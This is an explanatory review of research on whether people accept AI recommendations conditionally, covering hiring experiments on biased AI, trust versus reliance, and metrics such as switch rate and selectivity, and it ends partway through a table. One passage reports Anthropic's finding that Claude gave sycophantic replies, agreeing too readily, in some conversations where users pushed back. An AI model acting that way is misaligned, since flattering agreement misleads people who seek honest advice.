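# Do People Who Rely on AI Decisions Accept Them Unconditionally? Evidence and How to Judge It

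## What it means to rely on an AI decision and to accept it conditionally

People in hiring, medicine, finance and many other fields now make decisions with the help of AI systems. The system may recommend an option, rank the possibilities or make the decision itself. People can rely on such a system without accepting everything it produces. Psychologists, economists and engineers have studied for decades how often people accept the output and what makes them refuse.

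At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about an open job. Since 2023, a recommendation algorithm has shown them 100 suggested candidates at the start of each search. They may work through the list, ignore it, or take some names from it and find the rest themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed the logs of 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for 21,695, often depending on the industry and how difficult the job looked. Even recruiters who check the list leave most of it aside, because the typical job calls for contacting only about 21 people.

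### Use, trust, reliance and acceptance

A recruiter may open such a list every morning, write to some of the people on it and strike out others. Opening the list is enough to count as using the system, and the choice to use it may not be hers. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States about generative AI, the kind that writes text and summaries. Many described pressure to adopt it, and one said, "The company is asking us to use it." Daily use is therefore weak evidence of what a user thinks of the system.

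In *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, Lee and See (2004) write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". A person who trusts a machine expects it to further her goals, although the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if the machine fails. She relies on it when she acts on its output, whatever she thinks of it. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic control but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

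Acceptance applies to a particular output. The recruiter accepts a recommendation when she adopts it as her own decision and writes to that candidate. She can rely on the list every day and still accept only half the names on it.

Liking an adviser is also different from relying on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with no one. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money.

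When the decision is a quantity, people can also accept it partially, which labeling them as accepting or refusing would miss. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI. About 81% revised their portfolio, and nearly all of these moved toward the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change.

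### What acceptance can depend on

A person accepts an AI's output unconditionally if they accept it at the same rate regardless of its content, its quality or the case, and conditionally if that rate varies with something about the advice, the adviser, the case or their control over the outcome. Acceptance should be judged by behaviour, because people can misdescribe their own reliance. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed moved candidates on to interview "almost blindly" once an AI agent had approved them, yet still felt in control because she remained responsible.

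People can refuse advice on different grounds. The recommendation itself may seem wrong to our recruiter because the job requires a licence and the candidate has none. People can also judge an adviser's reasons separately from its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep time for one's children. When participants picked an adviser to consult, their most frequent choice, at 40%, was one that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values counted against, a conclusion they might well reject.

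She may instead go by the adviser's record. If last year's list led to good hires, she gives this year's the benefit of the doubt. That saves effort, but a record describes average performance and can't show which name on today's list is a bad choice. Philosophers who write about expertise have a related dispute over whether an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) explores a "total evidence" account, in which a reliable AI system's output is one reason among the user's others and the user keeps assessing how reliable the system is. Someone who let the output replace her own reasons could still choose carefully which systems to defer to, but whether she accepted a piece of advice would then depend on which system gave it and hardly at all on its content.

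People sometimes refuse an AI's decision for moral reasons. The recruiter could believe that an algorithm correctly predicts who will stay longest in a job, and still refuse to reject applicants for being likely to have children. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experimental studies of how people deal with machines, all from before today's chatbots, and found that people were reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. In one series of experiments, this was true even when the decision favoured the person it affected, which suggests that people weren't objecting only to bad outcomes.

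Acceptance can also depend on how much control an adviser has, even when its advice stays the same. When Park and colleagues asked people which of the three advisers they would consult on a new task, 12% of the choices were for none of them. That figure rose to 38% when the question was which adviser they would allow to act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures reflect what people said they would do.

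Of these grounds, only a judgement about the particular recommendation bears directly on whether that recommendation is correct. Whether a group's acceptance depends on anything at all is therefore a separate question from whether it depends on the advice being right. For example, a group might refuse every system that doesn't let it make the final decision, then approve whatever an advisory system proposes.

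### Why conditional acceptance can still be poor judgement

Suppose four recruiters review a list of 100 candidates, of whom 80 are suitable and 20 are not. The third recruiter strikes out the 20 who live furthest away, although distance has no bearing on suitability for the job.

| How the recruiter treats the list | Names struck out | Suitable people kept (of 80) | Unsuitable people kept (of 20) |
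|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Strikes out one name in five at random | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| Strikes out those who live furthest away | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| Checks each person's qualifications | 20 | 76 | 4 |

Three of the recruiters reject the same number of names. The one who rejects names at random still accepts unconditionally, because every name has the same chance of being accepted. The recruiter who decides by distance accepts conditionally but gains nothing by it. Both accept incorrect advice on 16 names (over-reliance) and reject correct advice on another 16 (under-reliance). Only the recruiter who checks qualifications shows much selectivity, which is the rate of accepting correct advice minus the rate of accepting incorrect advice.

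Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that researchers have not agreed on a normal rate for accepting AI recommendations, and list three tests for excessive reliance. The first is whether people accept more of the advice than the system's accuracy warrants. The second is whether they accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. The third, which is the most demanding, is whether the AI leads people to abandon right answers they would have given alone more often than wrong ones. The recruiter who strikes out names at random passes the first two tests, because she accepts 80% of a list that is 80% right and accepts suitable and unsuitable names at the same rate. Yet she rejects 16 suitable candidates in order to remove four unsuitable ones.

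Calibrated trust rises and falls with the AI's actual reliability, which makes it a stricter standard than conditional acceptance. Even calibrated trust can be coarse, so Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. For example, a recruiter may trust a list the right amount overall without knowing that it works well for nurses and badly for engineers.

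Accepting recommendations conditionally can also lead to worse decisions than always following them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test gave managers a recommendation they could overrule, though it was not a modern AI system. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. The economists concluded that managers often overrule such tests because of bias or error, and not only because they have information the test lacks.

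The opposite failing is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation without checking it adequately. It leads to errors of commission, as when the recruiter writes to an unsuitable person because the list ranks him highly, and errors of omission, as when she misses a good candidate because the list left that person out. Removing names from the list doesn't prevent omissions, and it doesn't correct problems in the earlier steps where AI is now used. Surati and colleagues found recruiters using generative AI to draft job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews. A recruiter may therefore weigh every candidate carefully without ever having examined the criteria she is using.

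### Whose acceptance it is

So far, the person accepting an AI decision has been the one who receives the advice. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), a review of research on automated decisions in workplaces, distinguishes this decision-maker from "second parties", whom the decision targets, and "third parties", who observe it. In hiring, these are the recruiter, the applicant and, for example, a newspaper reader who learns how the company hires.

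Acceptance means something different for the recruiter and the applicant. The recruiter adopts or rejects a recommendation. For the applicant, acceptance means consenting to a decision the AI has already made, or at least putting up with it, and she can show her refusal by complaining or withdrawing. Her compliance is weak evidence of consent. In one experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, either a robot or a human instructed people to keep working at a tedious task. People protested sooner and more often against the robot, yet about half of those it instructed continued to the end.

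A bystander gives an opinion on an AI decision but has nothing at stake. Hong, Choi and Williams put 233 people in this position in a 2020 experiment, asking them to read about an AI recruiter and judge it and its decisions separately. Vignette experiments like this one, in which people read about a situation and rate it, are cheap to run and common in this field. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* warns that heavy dependence on them may limit how far the findings generalise. People may condemn a decision in a vignette that they would let pass at work, with a deadline approaching and forty CVs still to read.

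### From autopilots to chatbots

Much of the vocabulary dates from the 1990s, when it described how people used machines that flew aircraft and steered ships. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They used "abuse" for the automation of a job by designers and managers without due regard for the people left working with the machine. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

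In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, algorithm appreciation, where people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to comparable advice from humans. Chugunova and Sele suggested that people welcome algorithmic advice as long as they keep the final decision, but resist handing over the decision itself, though they called this a hypothesis based on relatively few studies. Aversion and appreciation describe how people compare an algorithm with a human, not how they treat good and bad advice from the same source, so a group can show algorithm appreciation and still catch most of the algorithm's errors.

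Chatbots have since made AI advice common. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages to ChatGPT ask for advice or information. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that, in a sample of about 639,000 conversations with the company's Claude model from March and April 2026, roughly 6% concerned what the person should do in their own life.

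A chatbot also differs from a shortlist in that it may revise its advice to suit a person who objects. People pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in about 15% of those on other personal matters. Anthropic classed Claude's replies as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The company reports that the rate in relationship guidance halved with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. A person who argues with a chatbot and then follows its advice may be following her own opinion. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether anyone acted on the advice.

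## What people think of a biased AI's decisions, and what they do with them

Researchers usually study people's opinions of an AI's decisions and their use of its advice in separate experiments. They have run both kinds on biased hiring, and the results differ sharply. People who read about a sexist recruiting system condemn it, but most people who screen CVs with the help of a racially biased one choose the candidates it recommends.

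### The sexist recruiter

For *Sexist AI* (2020), Hong, Choi and Williams had 233 people each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recruiter evaluated job candidates. The AI recruiter was either a specialist or a generalist, and either sexist or not. Participants then answered an online questionnaire that measured how much of a moral violation they saw.

The experiment combined two theories. The first, "computers are social actors", comes from work by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. It holds that people "mindlessly" follow the same social rules with computers as with other people, without believing that the machine has feelings or deserves courtesy. The second, the elaboration likelihood model, is a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. When people are motivated and able to think about a message, they weigh its content (the "central route"). Otherwise they rely on superficial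 cues, such as the speaker's title (the "peripheral route").

A label like "specialist" may well be such a cue. Someone who responds mindlessly to a computer might think better of a specialist AI, just as they might defer to a person with an impressive job title. The label matters less to someone who thinks carefully about what the recruiter did.

Hong and colleagues concluded that mindlessness depends on the situation, specifically on which route people use to process the issue. Participants responded more strongly to the AI's sexism than to its status as a specialist, and the researchers describe sexism as the more human-like and emotionally engaging attribute. They also concluded that the social-actors theory can explain how people evaluate a machine they don't deal with themselves.

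Participants also judged the AI and its decisions separately, so a rating of one can't stand in for a rating of the other.

People's moral judgements in this experiment clearly depended on how the AI behaved. But participants neither received advice nor chose a candidate, so the conclusion that people do not accept AI decisions unconditionally is an inference from ratings. Participants also read a short text describing the recruiter's conduct, whereas an employer would have to notice a pattern across many candidates.

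### Whether people mind bias less when it comes from an algorithm

People may also disapprove of an AI more or less strongly than they would of a person who does the same thing. In another experiment, Hong, Wang and Lanz asked 284 people to assign responsibility for a car accident (*Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, 2020). Participants blamed an AI driver more than a human one, and they blamed either driver more when the accident was more severe.

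Most of the evidence suggests that discrimination outrages people less when an algorithm is responsible than when a human is. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, based its scenarios on a tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges. In the main test, 770 Americans read about a technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none. An audit had traced the problem to the first round of screening, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' moral outrage averaged 73.4 when the specialist was responsible and 61.1 when the algorithm was.

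Bigman and colleagues call this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit and attribute it to how people perceive motive. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 versus 75), and the difference in outrage nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for that rating. Motive could also explain why the car accidents produced the opposite result, since a driver doesn't need a bad motive to cause a crash.

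The deficit is modest. A first sample of 240 people did not show it reliably, and the researchers then registered a plan to recruit more. They found it again in scenarios about race and age, and in a sample of 1,503 people selected to resemble the British population, where it was smaller (0.26 standard deviations, against 0.42 in the main test). An average of 61 is still on the outraged side of the scale, so the deficit does not amount to acceptance. It may still have practical consequences. In other studies in the series, participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and they gave a company less credit when an algorithm had reduced gender inequality.

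The outrage deficit is better established than the explanation that it stems from perceived motive. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman also worked on the outrage deficit research, so the conflict isn't simply between rival camps. Blame may also follow a different pattern from outrage. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) used scenarios from driving, medicine and the military, and found in two studies that breaking a norm raised blame about equally for humans and machines.

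Lower outrage could make people less willing to resist discrimination, but the evidence for this is thin. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, gave people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports in which either AI systems or humans discriminated against women. In the Turkish study, participants saw about as much discrimination by the AI as by the humans. In both countries, they considered the AI less threatening to women. The two groups were equally willing to take collective action, such as signing a petition or joining a protest, and neither was more willing than a control group that had read about an unrelated topic. Since reading about human discrimination didn't make people more willing to act either, the result is weak evidence about AI in particular.

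People can also discover bias by using a system. *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in August 2024 with 437 American adults. Participants first read either an essay warning of gender bias in generative AI or a general introduction to the technology. They then used a mock image generator to draw people in two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer. Some saw only men, while others saw equal numbers of men and women.

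Among people who felt that others approve of using AI, seeing only men significantly lowered trust if they had not read the warning, but made no significant difference if they had. A warning may therefore protect trust in a biased system, perhaps because bias that people already expect doesn't disappoint them. So steady trust is poor evidence that users haven't noticed a problem.

### Who says they would question a biased recommendation

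A stated intention to object is closer to behaviour than outrage is, but people may not act on it. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, surveyed 387 people in the United States. Respondents imagined a friend who was like them in age, education and career but differed in race or, in another version, in gender. In each of seven scenarios, an automated system treated the friend worse, for example by offering a loan at a higher interest rate or jobs with lower pay. Respondents rated how likely they would be to question the outcome, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely).

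For racial bias, women averaged 3.71 and men 3.45. For gender bias, the figures were 3.55 and 3.38. All four are just above the midpoint, so the typical respondent leaned only slightly towards questioning the outcome.

Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to know which cultural values were associated with a willingness to question biased AI recommendations. People who put the group before the individual said they would be more likely to question them, as did people who valued clear rules. Respect for hierarchy and a long-term outlook made no significant difference.

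The survey also found that respondents who scored high on a "masculinity" scale were more likely to say they would question the recommendations, including those biased by gender. This is harder to believe, because the scale included a statement that men are preferable to women in high-level positions. Gupta and colleagues had predicted the result, arguing that such people care about merit. A simpler possible explanation for the correlation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. If so, the survey is weak evidence of who would actually object.

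### What people do with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, observed choices directly. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios. Each scenario presented five male candidates. Two White candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant) were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the CVs and then chose three people to interview. The researchers discarded trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice favoured one group by two to one.

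Each participant first chose without advice. They then faced three more scenarios in random order, with simulated AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the bias they had measured in three language models that can rank CVs, and they reversed its direction for some participants. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

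The table compares the AI's preference for White candidates with that of the participants, as the researchers' statistical model estimates it.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | High-status jobs: people favour White candidates | Low-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | Low-status jobs: people favour White candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
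| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured White candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They showed some resistance to severely biased advice, making choices that were significantly less lopsided than the recommendations, but they still chose both recommended candidates between 85% and 91% of the time.

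Only these figures for severe bias measure how often people followed the AI's advice. Under moderate bias, a group could match the AI's overall proportions while disagreeing with it about many individual candidates. Even the figures for severe bias need a baseline, because someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time. Compared with choices made without advice, severe bias shifted people's preferences by about 40 percentage points for high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, the shift was 43 points when the AI favoured White candidates and 28 when it favoured the other candidates.

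People with a low opinion of the AI could still be influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Participants who said the recommendations had been unimportant to them changed their choices by 49.3% on average when severe bias ran against common racial stereotypes, but by only 4% when it matched those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that asking people to rate the AI's advice would have missed much of its effect on their choices.

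The researchers also did not find that hiring experience or familiarity with AI in recruitment helped predict people's choices. Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it selected candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seems to have affected whom people preferred for which jobs, but the researchers do not report that it reduced the AI's influence on their choices.

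This experiment does not show that people accept whatever an AI proposes. The four qualified candidates were so similar that following the AI didn't mean interviewing a worse one, and a person with about a minute for each CV may sensibly use a recommendation to choose between them. The unfairness was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only one moderately biased set and one severely biased set. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject a plainly bad suggestion.

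In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues removed several of these excuses. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition problems and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals were paid according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

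About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others received advice from one of two AI models. The "fair" model did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers showed participants how much weight their model gave each characteristic. They also told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

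Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice of the fair and discriminatory models equally often, 55% of the time. A person choosing at random between two applicants would agree with the advice about half the time, so the professionals were far from obedient. Their choices still reflected their own preferences, including a preference for applicants of their own nationality, so they sometimes overrode the fair model in order to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices, but not bias by nationality.

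Acceptance here clearly depended on something other than whether the advice was sound. This poses a difficulty for European law, which requires human oversight of AI partly to protect against discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that oversight alone is not enough. The researchers interviewed some of the participants afterwards and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

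The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why agreement was so high in one and so low in the other. Unlike the Americans, the professionals had money at stake and could see differences between the applicants, and many already knew what sort of applicant they preferred. Any of these could have given them a reason to depart from the advice.

### Whether a person's role explains the gap

People's roles might explain the contrast between disapproval and compliance, because a decision-maker who needs help might be more forgiving of an AI than a bystander is.

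*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that partly tests this idea. It separated studies in which people only evaluated advice from studies in which they had to decide whether to take it. People who only evaluated showed no significant preference between human and AI content. Those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, although less so when the decision had little personal relevance. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found no sign of algorithm aversion among people who only evaluated answers to economic questions.

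In the meta-analysis, people who had to make decisions viewed AI less favourably than those who did not. If having to decide made people more receptive to AI, we would expect the opposite, so role alone cannot explain why people condemn biased systems and then follow them. This is only a partial test, because the meta-analysis compared AI advice with human advice, not biased AI with unbiased AI. People who prefer human advice may also still follow an AI when no human adviser is available, as was the case for everyone who screened CVs in Wilson and colleagues' study.

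The people affected by a decision have the most reason to object to it, yet they may see an unfavourable decision as fairer when it comes from an AI than from a person. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, tested this in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either an HR manager or an AI system settled the dispute. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while students who won rated the two about equally.

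The pattern held among 421 American adults who imagined a dispute over a bonus, with a difference of 0.53 points among those who lost. Participants who saw the decision-maker as fairer also found its decision more acceptable. Choi and Chao then tested a decision with a small real consequence. They told 218 students, regardless of performance, that their practice at a clicking task was unsatisfactory and that they had to complete five more rounds. Some students were told that an AI had judged them, and others that a research assistant had. The students considered the AI fairer, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round. The researchers' analysis suggests that the AI seemed fairer because people saw it as unemotional.

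Losing still affected students' fairness ratings more than who made the decision did. In the first experiment, students rated the AI about 0.9 points less fair when it ruled against them than when it ruled for them, although it had followed the same procedure. Their judgement was therefore conditional, but it depended on their own interests and a belief about machines, neither of which shows whether the decision was correct.

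The belief about machines may be open to correction. In the last experiment, with 1,092 people, Choi and Chao reminded some participants that an AI trained on managers' decisions can learn their biases. They conclude that the reminder removed the AI's advantage over a human manager. However, their test compared each group with the average of all the groups, and the estimates for participants who read the reminder fall roughly midway between those for the others. It is safer to say that the reminder appears to have reduced the advantage.

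These results may not apply to job applicants. Choi and Chao cite earlier research in which accepted applicants reacted more positively to a human decision-maker than to an algorithm, but rejected applicants showed no such preference. They suggest that applicants stand to gain something new, while employees in a dispute stand to lose something they already have.

Differences in what each group knew and was asked to judge may better explain the gap between disapproval and compliance. Bigman and colleagues told their participants that a company had hired almost no women and that the screening was to blame. The Americans who screened CVs saw one small set of candidates at a time and had no such summary. The professionals in Italy and Germany received a warning about the model as a whole, but they still had to choose between two particular applicants. People who know that a model favours men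 can't tell from that alone whether a particular man it recommends is the weaker candidate.

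## How to measure whether acceptance is conditional

Whether a group's acceptance of AI advice looks conditional depends partly on how researchers measure it. They can ask people how much they trust an AI or observe what people do with its advice. Behaviour is the better evidence, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have decided on their own.

### Self-reported trust and behaviour

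People who report more trust in an AI often follow it more, but the relationship is loose. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. They could use each verdict or choose to do more research, and afterwards they rated their trust in the system. The correlation between trust and use of the verdicts was 0.425, which means that differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people used them. Because participants rated their trust last, it may have been a result of their decisions as well as a cause.

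Even this figure needs caution. The sample consisted of three groups who saw different kinds of explanation, and the reported correlation was negative within each group. Negative correlations can combine into a positive one if the groups differ greatly in both trust and use of the AI, but these groups did not differ significantly in either, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

Other experiments found gaps between attitude and behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one unhelpful assistant unreliable (2.5 on a seven-point scale), yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants received no feedback, their ratings still reflected the assistants' quality to some extent, but their reliance did not. Ratings alone would have made participants look more selective than they were.

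*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance on the AI. Its standardised coefficient was 0.209, compared with 0.479 for the position people held before they talked to the AI. Self-reported trust matched behaviour more closely in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), where it was broadly consistent with how often people followed advice. Trust ratings can therefore help to explain behaviour, but researchers can't assume they are a substitute for observing it.

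Researchers who observe behaviour must also decide what counts as acceptance. In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false. People often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use its verdict. The new question measured reliance more directly, but someone who chooses to do more research hasn't quite rejected the verdict, since they may suspect the AI is right and still want to check.

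### What people would have decided without the advice

A recruiter who chooses the candidate an AI recommends may have preferred that candidate anyway. In the judge-adviser design, researchers therefore record the person's answer before showing them the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the initial answer matters ethically as well as statistically. For example, an AI whose advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis does harm, whereas one that repeats the doctor's own mistake only fails to help.

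Asking people to answer before they see the advice may, however, change how they respond to it. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, call the procedure somewhat artificial, because AI assistants outside the laboratory often show their advice straight away. They also cite evidence that assessing a problem independently reduces over-reliance. People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it. A group could therefore look more independent in an experiment than it would be at work.

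Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others answered first, then saw it and could revise. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, which makes the similar accuracy harder to interpret.

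Researchers can estimate how often people accept advice without asking for an initial answer by comparing a group that receives advice with one that doesn't. Suppose that 40% of people choose the AI's answer without advice and 70% choose it with advice. The advice could have changed the decisions of the 60% who would otherwise have chosen a different answer. The increase was 30 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 30/60, or 50%.

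*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation for experiments that had no initial answers. The calculation estimates the net effect on a group and can't show which individuals changed their minds. If some people adopt the AI's answer while others reject it out of distrust, the two reactions partly cancel out. The paper also set the acceptance rate to zero whenever a group moved away from the advice. This is sensible if the group was rejecting the advice, but it can inflate the average if the movement was due to chance.

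A third option is to observe the same people with and without advice. In one experiment whose data Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of colonoscopies, then diagnosed the same clips with AI advice at least two weeks later. This design avoids making people commit to an answer moments before they see the advice, but a doctor may diagnose the same clip differently on two occasions for reasons unrelated to the AI. A comparison group that repeated the task without advice would show how often this happens.

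Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is the most useful way to find out whether individuals can tell good advice from bad. Comparing people who get advice with people who don't better shows the effect of advice that is there from the start, as it usually is. Studies should use both methods where possible, because a large difference between the results would suggest that answering first had changed people's behaviour.

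### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

Researchers often report how frequently people's final decisions match the AI's, or how frequently people change their minds. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define these two rates as follows:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

switch rate = disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

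Suppose a reviewer decides 300 cases, initially agrees with the AI in 200 of them, and switches to its answer in 30 of the other 100. Her agreement rate is 230/300, or 77%, but her switch rate is only 30%. If she had ignored the AI, her agreement rate would still have been 67%.

A common error, and sometimes a large one, is to count people as accepting AI advice when they already agreed with it before seeing it. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people and AI systems initially disagreed in only about a third of cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines "adherence" as any final verdict that equals the AI's advice, which includes verdicts people would have reached alone. This definition correctly captures how often people end up agreeing with the AI, but it doesn't isolate the influence of the advice.

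For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a buyer first values a car at £6,000, an AI values it at £8,000 and the buyer settles on £7,000, the weight is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went beyond the advice, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and unstable when the two are close.

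An average weight can also mislead. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, but also if half the group adopts it completely and the other half ignores it.

None of these measures alone shows whether acceptance depends on the advice being right. For estimates, researchers can compare how much weight people give to accurate and inaccurate advice. For choices, they need two acceptance rates, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice.

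### Whether people accept the right advice

Let H be the rate at which people accept correct advice and F the rate at which they accept incorrect advice. Both rates cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

selectivity = H − F

Schemmer and colleagues instead proposed one measure of relying on the AI when it is right and another of relying on oneself when the AI is wrong:

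relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to its answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

When a question has only two answers, either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. Relative AI reliance then equals H, and relative self-reliance equals 1 − F. With more than two answers, they can disagree and both be wrong, and neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures includes those cases.

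A study should report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with another type of explanation, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Three reviewers each disagree with an AI on 100 cases that have two possible answers. The AI is right in 60 cases and the reviewer in the other 40. Reviewer A switches to the AI's answer in 90% of cases, whether the AI is right or wrong. Reviewer B switches in 60% of cases when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong. Reviewer C switches in 30% of all cases. The table also includes people who always or never switch. Its last two columns come from signal detection theory,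 explained below.

| Reviewer | Correct advice accepted (of 60) | Incorrect advice accepted (of 40) | Final answers right (of 100) | Switch rate | Selectivity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 36 | 58 | 90% | 0 points | 0 | −1.3 |
| B | 36 | 8 | 68 | 44% | 40 points | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 18 | 12 | 46 | 30% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always switches | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0 points | – | – |
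| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0 points | – | – |

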